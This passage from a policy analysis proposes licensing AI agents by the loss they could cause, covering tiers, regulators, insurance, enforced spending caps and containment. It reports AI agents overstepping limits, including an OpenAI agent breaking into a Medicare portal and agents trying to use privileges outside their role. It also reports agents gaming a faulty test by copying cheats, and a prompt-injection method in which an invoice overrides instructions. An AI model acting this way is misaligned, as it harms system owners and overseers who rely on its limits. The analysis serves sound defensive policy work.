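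The illustrative scheme counts only the time employees lose when they can't log in, so it puts the password-reset agent in Tier 1. But an intruder could do far more damage by persuading the agent to reset a finance manager's password and then logging in as the manager. If the manager's account can send $400,000, the reset lets the intruder send that much.

The scheme can correct this with a rule about access. If an agent can let someone into an account, its worst credible loss must include everything that person could do with the account. The password-reset agent would then belong in Tier 3, even though it can't send a payment itself.

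Tier 3 would be excessive for most resets, and the retailer can easily avoid it. Suppose 40 of its 2,000 accounts can approve payments, change other people's permissions or manage servers. The retailer could block the agent from resetting those accounts and have their owners visit the IT desk instead. The other 98% of employees would still get automatic resets.

If an intruder could order $1,500 of goods through each ordinary account, and took over 50 accounts in a day before anyone noticed, the loss would be $75,000, which puts the agent in Tier 2. The agent would also need a personal data endorsement, because an intruder could read the employees' mailboxes.

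The retailer would have to run 3,000 tests, including attempts by impostors, and hold $75,000 in insurance or reserves. The agent should also notify employees when their passwords are reset, through a channel that doesn't depend on the password, such as a text message. If logging in also required a code from the employee's phone, a reset alone might not let an intruder in. The retailer could claim credit for that safeguard after testing it.

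The list of 40 accounts has to stay up to date. An employee who moves from customer service to finance may gain the power to approve payments while keeping the same account. Unless the retailer adds that account to the list, the password-reset agent will return to Tier 3 even though its own permissions have not changed. A licence condition could require the system that grants financial powers to update the list automatically.

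## Who holds the licence, who issues it and who pays for damage

For most AI agents, the licence should be held by the operator, who chooses the agent's permissions and so largely determines how much damage it can do. For consumer services such as OpenAI's Dots, the company that runs the service should hold the licence, because one company is easier to license than millions of subscribers. Existing regulators could issue many of the licences. Insurance could pay for ordinary losses, but probably not for a fault that affects thousands of agents at once.

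### How road law divides the duties

The driver of a gasoline truck must hold the right licence, and the manufacturer must build the truck to meet safety standards. The company that runs the truck must have insurance, and the insurer pays the people the truck injures, up to the policy's limit.

The table compares these roles with the ones around the online retailer's payments agent, which can spend up to $5,000 a day.

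| | Who it is | Closest role on the road | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Employee who tells the agent which invoices to pay | Dispatcher who gives the driver an address | Instructions |
| Operator | The retailer | Carrier | Permissions, spending limits and human approval |
| Developer | Company that trained the model | Vehicle maker and, in part, driver | How the model behaves |
| Tool provider | The bank | Owner of a bridge with a weight limit | Which payments go through |

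If only the employee needed a licence, the retailer could raise the agent's limit to $500,000 a day without telling the authority. If only the developer needed one, the authority would examine a company that doesn't know how much money is in the retailer's account. The bank knows the balance but can't see whether the agent also has access to customer records.

Licensing only the operator has a weakness too, because an operator such as a retailer can't inspect the model or stop the developer from changing it. Interface describes a "many hands" problem: so many companies contribute to an agent that an injured person may struggle to prove which one was at fault. It adds that companies deploying AI often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have little power to negotiate contracts. A licensing law could therefore require developers to give operators test results and notice of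 changes, whatever the contract says.

The user of a consumer agent is often also its operator. A Dots subscriber decides which accounts to connect, but OpenAI runs the agent's computer and decides which actions need approval. Making every subscriber apply for a licence would overwhelm the authority. The authority could instead license OpenAI and set a spending limit for the service, and subscribers could choose lower limits for themselves.

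### Licensing users

The idea closest to an ordinary driving licence would require people to pass a test before they use advanced AI. In one version, users would spend five to twelve hours on an online course and exam. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and AI companies would have to check that their customers had one.

Supporters hope this would reduce misuse and carelessness. A course could teach people that an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document or report success when it has failed. But a criminal can pass an exam as easily as anyone else, and this version leaves out background checks to keep costs down.

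It would also give everyone the same licence, whatever their agents could do. American states made a similar mistake before 1986, when people who had passed a driving test in a small sedan could drive a tractor-trailer. The proposal relies on the EU's high-risk list to decide which systems need licensed users, so a recruiter with a CV screener would need a licence, while an employee whose agent can empty the company's bank account probably would not.

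Some critics reject licensing altogether because the state ultimately backs any licence with force. The same is true of truck licences, so the objection depends on whether the danger is large enough to justify compulsion. It surely isn't for someone who only uses AI to summarise meetings. Critics also expect a committee to write arbitrary rules under pressure from interest groups, which established companies could then use against competitors. This objection is harder to dismiss, because there is no evidence that a short course makes people safer with agents. Britain's trial of a revised driving test found no difference in collisions.

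Training makes more sense for the few people who supervise dangerous agents. For example, the retailer's database agent needs two people to approve each deletion. The operator's licence could require both to show, on a copy of the database, that they can spot a bad request.

### Certifying models and registering agents

Certification could spare operators from repeating each other's tests. Suppose 500 retailers use the same payments agent, with the same model and tools. If each retailer does 3,000 test runs, they do 1.5 million in total. If a testing company instead does 3,000 runs and each retailer adds 100 to check its own setup, the total is 53,000.

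A certificate like this would have to name the model version, the instructions and the tools. It would not cover a retailer that connected the agent to a different payment system, and it would not show how much money the agent could access. It would work best as evidence in an operator's application, like the autonomy certificates others have proposed.

Registration is less demanding than licensing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) supports separate registers for advanced models and for autonomous agents. The model register comes from a 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested a model and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to meet any safety standard.

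Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered or face a penalty. Employers must already make a similar check that new employees can legally work in the country. Buyers would do much of the enforcement, and foreign developers would have to register to sell to businesses. The government could also stop businesses from using a model by suspending its registration. Hadfield suggests that software might need to check the register each time it calls the model.

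Registration that the government can suspend is close to a licence that every applicant receives automatically. Suspension is also imprecise, because it would stop a hospital's medicine orders along with thousands of harmless meeting summaries. It could be more precise if the register listed each agent with its operator and permissions, because the authority could then suspend only the agents that make payments.

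### Britain's financial regulator as a live example

The FCA's statement of 24 November 2026 shows how a regulator can license by activity without a new law. Stan reports that Parliament decides which activities need approval, so an agent's actions can bring a company under the existing rules, whatever the company calls itself.

Albu lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Suppose a social media platform offers a shopping assistant that compares sofas. If the assistant later starts to recommend a particular loan to pay for the sofa, that could count as a promotion or as advice. If it then arranges the loan, that could count as credit broking. The platform would need to reconsider whether it needs authorisation each time, even if the model stayed the same.

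Albu reports that the FCA wants financial firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what they might owe if a payment goes wrong. Firms also need a way to tell when they are dealing with an agent and to find out what the customer has allowed it to do. Senior managers are accountable for the AI models in their area.

The FCA's consumer guidance describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA also encourages people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong. It has since given firms examples of good and poor practice and stressed that agents need clear limits (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

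This approach covers companies that provide financial services to others. A retailer that pays its own bills isn't selling a payment service, so it would presumably need no authorisation for its payments agent. A thief who took over that agent could still steal $35,000 in a week.

The FCA also wrote to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November, jointly with the Competition and Markets Authority, the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom (DRCF, 2026). The four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

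KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two published accounts of the letter, reports that companies must check before launch whether they need authorisation or registration. They must also address fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their existing duties to customers. Some developers had already talked to the regulators, but engagement "has not been consistently early or open", according to a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026).

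The letter creates no new licence. It follows the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from October on how existing law applies to personal agents. KBY Technologies quotes the statement's position that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO took the same position that month. An operator in Britain therefore can't expect to avoid blame by arguing that the agent made the decision.

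### One regulator or several

Existing regulators know their industries and have powers to investigate and punish. Businesses seem to prefer them. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI* reports that organisations responding to a DRCF pilot wanted regulators to focus on real-world impact and wanted no new act of Parliament specifically for agents. Companies have an interest in avoiding new laws, but a licence tied to possible damage would also focus on impact.

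One agent can fall under several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud with personal data inside a streaming service, a case that could involve all four DRCF members. Rijo (2026) explains in *DRCF* that the forum helps them coordinate but can't break a deadlock between them.

Endorsements could reduce this problem. One authority could take the operator's application and issue the basic licence, while the FCA approved endorsements for handling money and the ICO approved those for handling personal data. American states already license truck drivers this way, since drivers can't get a hazardous materials endorsement until the TSA approves them.

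Some dangerous work has no obvious regulator. For example, no financial or medical authority would normally examine an agent that can delete a retailer's customer database. Loosemore points to another gap in the oversight of agents that use public services on a citizen's behalf. A mistaken benefits claim could cost someone their income, yet Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on such agents. A new authority might therefore be most useful for work that existing regulators don't cover.

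### When an update should trigger a new test

A developer can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a truck changes little between a driver's test and the next day's work. British regulators expect companies to keep track of changes to their products. An application that only presents financial information could later gain functions that need authorisation, according to Business Quarter. The joint letter also requires companies to assess product changes against the same rules as the original launch, according to KBY Technologies. Neither account covers what companies should do when a new model takes over the same functions.

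Repeating every test after every update would be expensive. Suppose a developer releases a new version each month and each test run costs 50 cents. Retesting a Tier 3 agent, which needs 30,000 runs per version, would cost $180,000 a year, compared with $18,000 for a Tier 2 agent.

The testing and paperwork could also make agents less safe. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), a law review article by Guha and colleagues, warns that paperwork for each new release would delay updates, which often fix important faults. If an operator had to finish 30,000 test runs before installing a security fix, attackers would have longer to exploit the flaw.

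The requirements could depend on what has changed:

| Change | Effect on tier | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Small fix to the surrounding software | None | Record it and test the affected part |
| New model version | None | Do a short test before switching and the full test within a month |
| New tool | May rise | Recalculate the worst credible loss before connecting it |
| Higher spending limit | May rise | Get approval first if the agent would cross a cutoff |

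For the payments agent, the short test might be 300 runs. If a new model failed seriously once in every 100 tasks, the test would have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure. But 300 runs would be too few to confirm that the model met the Tier 2 standard of one failure in 1,000, so the retailer could cut the agent's limit from $5,000 to $500 a day until the full test was finished. That would reduce the most a thief could take in a week from $35,000 to $3,500.

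New tools need careful review because they can let an agent do more than their names suggest. For example, an email account for answering suppliers could also let the payments agent reset passwords for other accounts, which would raise the agent's worst credible loss.

The operator may not know that the model has changed, because many agents use models that run on the developer's computers, and some products send different tasks to different models. A licence could require operators to use models only from developers who announce new versions in advance and keep the old one available for a month. If a product switches between models automatically, the operator would have to test all of them.

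### Insurance as a condition of the licence

US truckers must have more insurance for more dangerous loads, and the illustrative scheme similarly requires cover equal to the agent's worst credible loss. An operator that can't find an insurer therefore can't run the agent unless it has enough money in reserve.

It also gives operators a reason to narrow an agent's permissions. Suppose each of the retailer's insured agents has a 1 percent chance per year of causing its worst credible loss, and that there are no smaller losses or insurer's costs.

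| | Cover | Basic yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Payments agent | $35,000 | $350 |
| Database agent that can delete backups | $2.5 million | $25,000 |
| Database agent that can't | $60,000 | $600 |

Taking away the power to delete backups would save the retailer $24,400 a year. Real premiums would be harder to set, because insurers have little history from which to estimate that 1 percent. A cautious insurer might charge several times as much or refuse cover. The authority should therefore let operators use reserves instead, though this favours companies with plenty of cash.

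An operator can't assume that its ordinary business policy covers damage caused by an agent. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. An authority that made insurance compulsory would have to specify which failures a policy must cover. Otherwise, operators could meet the requirement with a policy that excluded the most likely losses.

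Under Britain's law on automated vehicles, the insurer compensates the injured person first and then recovers the money from whichever company was responsible, so victims can be paid quickly. Interface recommends something similar for agents. If a retailer's agent leaked a supplier's bank details and a thief took $20,000, the retailer's insurer would pay the supplier straight away. The insurer could later claim the money from the developer if a faulty update had caused the leak. The insurer, not the supplier, would have to find out which company was at fault, and it would need good logs to do so.

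Interface also warns against moving all liability to developers. If operators never had to pay, they might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents. Its proposal dates from April 2025, when automated vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so it could not use evidence of how well the British system worked.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 operators each insure a database agent for $2.5 million. If each has a 1 percent chance a year of a full loss, insurers can expect about 100 claims in an average year, costing $250 million. But if all the agents use the same model and a bad update makes them all delete their databases, the claims come to $25 billion in one day. Premiums based on the average year would cover only 1 percent of that.

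Insurers could protect themselves by capping what they pay for any one event, but then some operators' claims would go unpaid. Governments could cover the rest, as some do for nuclear accidents, but taxpayers would then bear the largest losses. Staggering updates so that the agents don't all change on the same day would cost less. Insurance cannot repair some harms, such as a death.

### The case against licensing

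A licensing scheme may be impractical to set up. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, explains that licensing AI would need a dedicated agency, clear rules on who qualifies, and standards for testing before release. Creating these would take months, if not years. The brief also warns that licences could burden companies with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate power in a few large firms. It adds that registration, disclosure and auditing share many of these problems.

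The FCA's approach partly answers the first concern because it relies on an existing agency and authorisation system, but it doesn't supply the testing standards. An authority could begin with requirements that are easy to check, such as a spending cap that the bank enforces, and add test scores later.

The cost to small firms is a stronger objection. A licence that costs $20,000 in fees and staff time would take 4 percent of the revenue of a business that earns $500,000 a year, but only 0.004 percent for one that earns $500 million. Participants in a DRCF series on agents said that small firms already find privacy rules time-consuming and want clearer guidance from regulators.

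Exempting the lowest tier would remove this cost for most small firms, if their agents can do little damage. Safety researchers could also be exempt when they run agents in a sealed test environment. Guha and colleagues note that US securities law places fewer requirements on smaller companies. But an exemption for agents should depend on the damage an agent could do, not the size of the business, because a three-person company can run an agent with access to thousands of medical records.

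Even with exemptions, large companies would have some advantage. A big software company could afford to certify its payments agent and sell it to every retailer, while a new competitor might run out of money during testing. Published tests that any qualified laboratory could run would help. So would a cheap temporary licence with a low spending limit, which would let the new company earn some income while it gathered evidence for a full licence.

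Regulators may also lack the skills to judge applications. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical work AI governance requires, argues that public bodies need more technical expertise to set and enforce rules. Without it, they may have to trust whatever operators submit. Guha and colleagues describe a similar failure in American food labelling, where the Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

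Sector regulators understand the possible harm but would still need engineers. Hadfield suggests two other ways to get expertise: a register's staff could build it by studying what developers disclose, and private companies could compete to provide regulatory services under government supervision. Private testers can be lax, as Arizona found with its truck-driving examiners, so the authority would still need enough experts to check their work.

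Operators abroad are perhaps the hardest problem. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin separates rules on using AI from rules on developing it, and argues that no single country can limit what AI systems are capable of. A licence for operators regulates use, so it doesn't depend on stopping development elsewhere. But an operator in another country could run an unlicensed agent that writes to people in Britain or buys from British shops.

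Tool providers can refuse to deal with unlicensed agents. Some companies already choose which agents to accept for commercial reasons. According to KBY Technologies, Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, while Walmart lets outside agents in through its own gateway. If banks and shops had to turn away unlicensed agents, a foreign operator would have a reason to apply for a licence. Banks and shops would first need a reliable way to recognise an agent, which is difficult when it uses a browser as a person would.

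## Enforcing the limits when agents act, gain access and run in large numbers

A licence that limits a payments agent to $5,000 a day does little good unless some system blocks payments above that limit. For a single agent, enforcing such a limit is mostly ordinary security engineering. It gets harder when an operator runs a thousand agents, because small limits add up and agents built on the same model can fail together. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into an Australian government data portal in June 2026. Granted permissions are therefore a sound basis for an agent's tier only if something other than the agent enforces them.

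### From a tier to a working limit

The online retailer's payments agent is in Tier 2 because it can pay up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day. Suppose it asks to pay a supplier $450. The payment system could run five checks before any money moves:

| Check | What the agent may do | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Act under its own name, for a named finance manager | A payment sent with another agent's credential |
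| Tool | Read invoices, look up suppliers, submit payments | A change to a supplier's bank details |
| Value | Pay up to $500 | A payment of $600 |
| Running total | Spend up to $5,000 a day | A $450 payment when the agent has already spent $4,700 |
| Approval | Pay a new supplier once a person agrees | A payment to a new supplier that nobody has approved |

In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft engineers Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues describe a similar system for agents that help to run a large cloud network. Its checks on values mattered a great deal, because an agent with permission to look up network devices could map the entire network unless the system also limited which devices it could name. Other checks depend on the circumstances. For example, an agent might be allowed to act only during an active incident,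 and on no more than ten devices.

The identity check is easy to neglect. If an agent uses an employee's login, the bank can't tell whether the employee or the agent sent a payment, and staff can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keeping all the identities in one central list. It also advises that an agent working for an employee shouldn't be able to do anything the employee can't. Under that rule alone, a finance director's agent could still inherit very wide powers, so Malik and colleagues' system allows only what both the person's permissions and the agent's role permit.

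Permissions can also expire. One case study in IMDA's guidance describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum amount it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker who tricks it can't make it reveal them.

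In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important AI security priority. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

### Why a built-in limit is stronger than an instruction

An instruction such as "never pay more than $500" is just part of the text a model processes, and a fraudulent invoice can add text that contradicts it. A check in the payment system only compares the payment with the limit, so the invoice's wording doesn't affect the result. The operator can test the check thoroughly by trying $500 and $501, but no set of tests covers every document that might mislead a model.

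Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, tested this difference by offering a $5,000 bounty to people who could manipulate an agent. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded 74.6 percent of the time. Under a restrictive policy, which software checked before every tool call, none of 879 attempts succeeded. Uchibeke works for the company behind the software, and zero successes in 879 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about one in 290. But the gap is very large, because an attacker who gets the model to request a payment still gets nothing if the system refuses to send it.

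Built-in limits also help when nobody is attacking. Malik and colleagues found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their role because the models wrongly treated those tools as available. Over eight months, the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges, and the agents made no unauthorised changes. This was partly because the agents could do so little. In the core network systems they could only read data, and any change went through a fixed, previously tested program. The system wrongly refused only 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at the reported rate of 450 agent operations a day.

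However, a fixed limit stops only the actions someone thought to forbid. If a person has approved a fake supplier, a $450 payment to that supplier passes every check in the table. Uchibeke acknowledges that the software doesn't prevent harm from actions within an agent's authority. IMDA says that some risks, such as harmful content, are hard to describe in fixed rules, and that another model may be better at detecting them.

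Uchibeke's software runs its checks in the program that surrounds the model, so it offers no protection if an attacker takes over that program. A cap enforced by the bank would still hold. A licence should therefore require the system that holds the money or data to enforce any limit that the agent's tier depends on. If the check breaks down, the system should refuse the action, because a delayed invoice is usually a much smaller problem than an unchecked one.

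### How many actions people would have to approve

Human approval is expensive because every request takes staff time. Suppose an operator's agents take one million actions a month, of which 0.8 percent are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its customers' tool calls. Also suppose an automatic filter selects the actions a person must approve, catching 99 percent of the irreversible ones and wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest.

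| | Actions | Sent to a person | Not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 8,000 | 7,920 | 80 |
| Reversible | 992,000 | 19,840 | 972,160 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,760 | 972,240 |

Although the filter is quite accurate, only 29 percent of the requests concern irreversible actions, because reversible actions are much more common. At one minute each, the requests would take 463 hours a month, enough for more than three full-time reviewers. At five minutes each, they would occupy about 17. The filter would also let 80 irreversible actions through without review.

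Most irreversible actions are correct, such as sending an email the customer was waiting for. If one in 1,000 irreversible actions were a mistake, reviewers would see about one mistake in every 3,500 requests. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, which makes it very hard to stay attentive.

IMDA warns about both alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. It recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk approvals. The guidance is sensible but includes no figures for how many bad requests a tired reviewer misses. In their model of large groups of agents, Nagaraj and Lee assume that review becomes saturated under stress, so it works least well when agents are doing the most harm.

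An authority could measure how often reviewers miss bad requests by requiring operators to plant known ones in the review queue. Some airports test their screeners similarly, by adding an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. If the retailer's reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted requests, the retailer could assume that review stops about 90 percent of mistakes, but no more.

Fewer requests would help too. In another of IMDA's case studies, the Chinese technology company Tencent lets its coding agent read files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent within a project. This avoids repeated questions, but a permanent approval covers later uses that nobody reviews. Tencent's system therefore asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

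A better filter has a limited effect. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of reversible actions, reviewers would get 12,880 requests, of which 61 percent would be irreversible, but the filter would still miss the same 80 irreversible actions. It may be better to use exact rules to choose actions for review by the damage they could do. Software can read the amount of a payment and check whether the supplier is new without guessing. If such rules picked out 400 actions a month, reviewers would get about 20 each working day and could examine them properly. Spending caps would limit the damage from the rest. For example, 80 unreviewed payments of at most $500 each could lose no more than $40,000.

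### Payments that stay just under a limit

Suppose a person must approve any payment above $5,000. A thief who controlled the agent could steal $98,000 without anyone's approval by making 20 payments of $4,900. Even without fraud, an agent trying to finish its task might split a payment. If the system rejected a $9,800 invoice as too large, the agent might pay it in two halves.

The remedy is to limit the running total as well as each payment. The example in Uchibeke's paper combines a limit of $5,000 per payment with a cap of $25,000 a day. The thief could send only five payments of $4,900 in a day, or $24,500 in total, before the system refused the sixth.

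If a daily total resets at midnight, the thief could send $24,500 just before and another $24,500 just after. A total for the previous 24 hours would prevent that. The thief could still take $24,500 every day, or $735,000 in 30 days, so the system also needs weekly and monthly totals. The totals should cover everything that leaves the account, since the thief could get around a limit on each recipient by using several.

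The same approach works for data. An agent that may open 100 customer records at a time could copy a million in 10,000 requests unless the database counted how many it had opened. In each case, the count has to be kept outside the agent, where neither a mistake nor an attacker can reset it.

A cap on running totals will sometimes block honest work, for example when the retailer pays many suppliers at the end of a quarter. A manager could approve a higher cap for that day, after which the usual cap would return automatically. If such increases became routine, the authority should base the agent's tier on the higher cap.

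### Small limits multiplied by a thousand agents

If the retailer ran 1,000 copies of its payments agent, each with a cap of $5,000 a day, they could spend $5 million a day in total. Judged separately, each copy would be in Tier 2, with a worst credible loss of $35,000 over the week between account checks. Together they could lose $35 million in that week, well above the $10 million limit of Tier 3, so the illustrative scheme would not license them.

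The authority should therefore calculate the loss for all the agents that a single fault or attacker could affect. The operator can reduce that loss by capping the whole fleet's daily spending. With a cap of $50,000, any agent could still spend up to $5,000 a day, but only ten could do so on the same day. The fleet could lose at most $350,000 in a week, which belongs in Tier 3. If the retailer also checked its account every day, the maximum loss would be $50,000 and the fleet would be back in Tier 2.

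A fleet cap needs a shared count of what all the agents spend. Suppose $1,000 remains under the cap and two agents each ask to spend $1,000 at the same moment. If the bank checks the remaining amount for both requests before recording either payment, it will approve both. It can avoid this by reserving the money for one request before it checks the other. If the retailer uses two banks, neither can see the total spending, so the retailer could give each bank half of the cap to enforce.

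Some agents can also create other agents to help them. IMDA notes that current identity systems handle this poorly, and it recommends that authority generally not be transferable. If a parent agent delegates, its helpers should share its allowance. An agent with a $5,000 allowance and its ten helpers should be able to spend $5,000 in total, not $5,000 each.

A company might also avoid a fleet cap by dividing its agents among several subsidiaries. The authority could prevent this by counting all agents under common control together.

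Fixed fleet caps suit consumer services less well. If a million subscribers could each spend $200 a day through their agents, the fleet could spend $200 million a day. A much lower cap might block thousands of ordinary purchases on a busy shopping day. The provider could instead pause purchases that fit an unusual pattern, such as many agents suddenly buying from the same new shop.

### Agents that fail together

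A bad update that makes every agent on one model fail at once, or a newly discovered trick that works on all of them, would threaten an operator with a large fleet and its insurers. Nagaraj and Lee prove, under simplified assumptions, that adding more agents doesn't dilute the risk from a shared fault.

Suppose each agent has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $10,000 in a month. The figures are invented, and the table compares two extreme cases:

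| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per agent | $50 | $50 |
| Loss per agent in the worst 1% of months, with 1,000 agents | About $120 | $5,000 |
| The same, with 10,000 agents | About $70 | $5,000 |

With 1,000 independent agents, about five fail in a typical month and about 12 in a very bad one. If the agents share a fault, nothing goes wrong in 199 months out of 200, but in the remaining month every agent fails and the operator loses $10 million. Half of the worst 1 percent of months contain such a failure, so the average loss across that worst 1 percent is $5,000 per agent. An operator whose agents share a fault could go years before its first loss, so a clean record is weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

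Running each half of the fleet on a different, unrelated model would reduce the largest single loss to $5 million. Such losses would happen about twice as often, but the operator would be more likely to survive one. The benefit would disappear if the same trick worked on both models. In Nagaraj and Lee's basic model, the operator can reduce the shared part of the risk of irreversible harm only by preventing the action or by reducing the share of agents exposed to the same fault.

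Faults can also spread from one agent to another. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises in turn:

branching ratio = connections per agent × chance that the fault passes along each one

Suppose each of 1,000 agents can send work to ten others, and a fault has a 20 percent chance of passing along each connection. The branching ratio, which is the average number of agents a faulty agent would pass the fault to, is then 2, and a large outbreak would affect about 80 percent of the fleet. If each agent had four connections, the ratio would be 0.8 and an outbreak would stop after about five agents on average. An outbreak can keep growing only if the ratio is above 1.

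The operator could also divide the fleet into ten isolated groups of 100. An outbreak that started in one group could then affect only about 80 agents. But an attacker who got into all ten groups would have the same effect as before. These results come from a model with random connections, and nobody has measured the ratio for real fleets of agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence each other without any technical fault. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that honest code couldn't pass, and their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the latest code from six neighbours.

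The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Some 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of the code in these networks was labelled "accepted", so the agents were copying work that nobody had approved.

Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent, compared with 30 percent without them. In smaller teams, a warning was much less effective once the shared record listed the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents who read the warning still cheated. Many agents also copy a cheat marked as rejected, so operators should remove bad work from shared records instead of just labelling it.

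Restarting agents may also help. Of the fresh agents given a new problem and only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 percent cheated, not far above the 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. Cheating also didn't persist in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. It is therefore unclear how often cheating would spread through a company's fleet of agents.

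The rule the agents broke was also only an instruction, with no built-in limit to enforce it. The experiments therefore aren't evidence that cheating could spread past a spending cap enforced by the bank, but they are a good reason to test agents in groups before licensing a fleet.

### The Medicare breach

During a task, an AI agent can gain access that it did not have at the start. An overloaded truck is also dangerous, but somebody has to load it, and a weighbridge can detect the extra weight.

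On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which is run by Services Australia, the agency that owns the portal. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

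The immediate damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but there was no evidence it had seen patient records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that three other government systems may have been compromised.

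It took 83 days for OpenAI to tell Services Australia:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
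| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |

Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). The Queenslander reports that OpenAI later apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

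The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

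Australia's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company criminally responsible for not stopping certain harm. The government also plans a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have learned of it about four weeks earlier. That would still have been almost eight weeks after the breach, because OpenAI found it only by looking back through old runs. A licence for agents with internet access should therefore set a reporting deadline and also require operators to monitor the agents' connections to outside systems while the agents are running.

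### Whether tiers can rest on granted permissions

The Medicare breach shows that a scheme based only on granted permissions can badly underestimate the damage an agent could cause. Such a scheme would put an agent that researches medical spending in Tier 1, because its job is to read public statistics and write a report. The illustrative scheme already counts what an agent could do by resetting someone's password, but not what it could do in a system it has no permission to enter.

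The opposite approach would base the tier on everything an agent could reach if it misbehaved. That would be safer in principle but unworkable. Almost any agent with an internet connection might find a vulnerable server, so nearly all would end up in the highest tier. Nobody could list the systems at risk either, since their owners often don't know about the vulnerabilities.

The European drone rules offer a better model because they set containment requirements separately from the main requirements. A scheme for agents could likewise base an agent's tier on the permissions it is granted, provided that an independent system enforces them, and have a separate requirement covering the agent's ability to escape containment.

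The containment requirement would depend partly on the model. If two agents have the same internet access, the one whose model can break into ordinary websites is more dangerous. A scheme based on consequence therefore can't ignore capability altogether, although capability would matter only for agents with a route to outside systems:

| | Model performs poorly in hacking tests | Model performs well in hacking tests |
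|---|---|---|
| No route to outside systems | Tier based on permissions | Tier based on permissions, once the operator has tested the barriers |
| Open internet access | Tier based on permissions, with monitoring | At least Tier 3, unless the operator adds containment |

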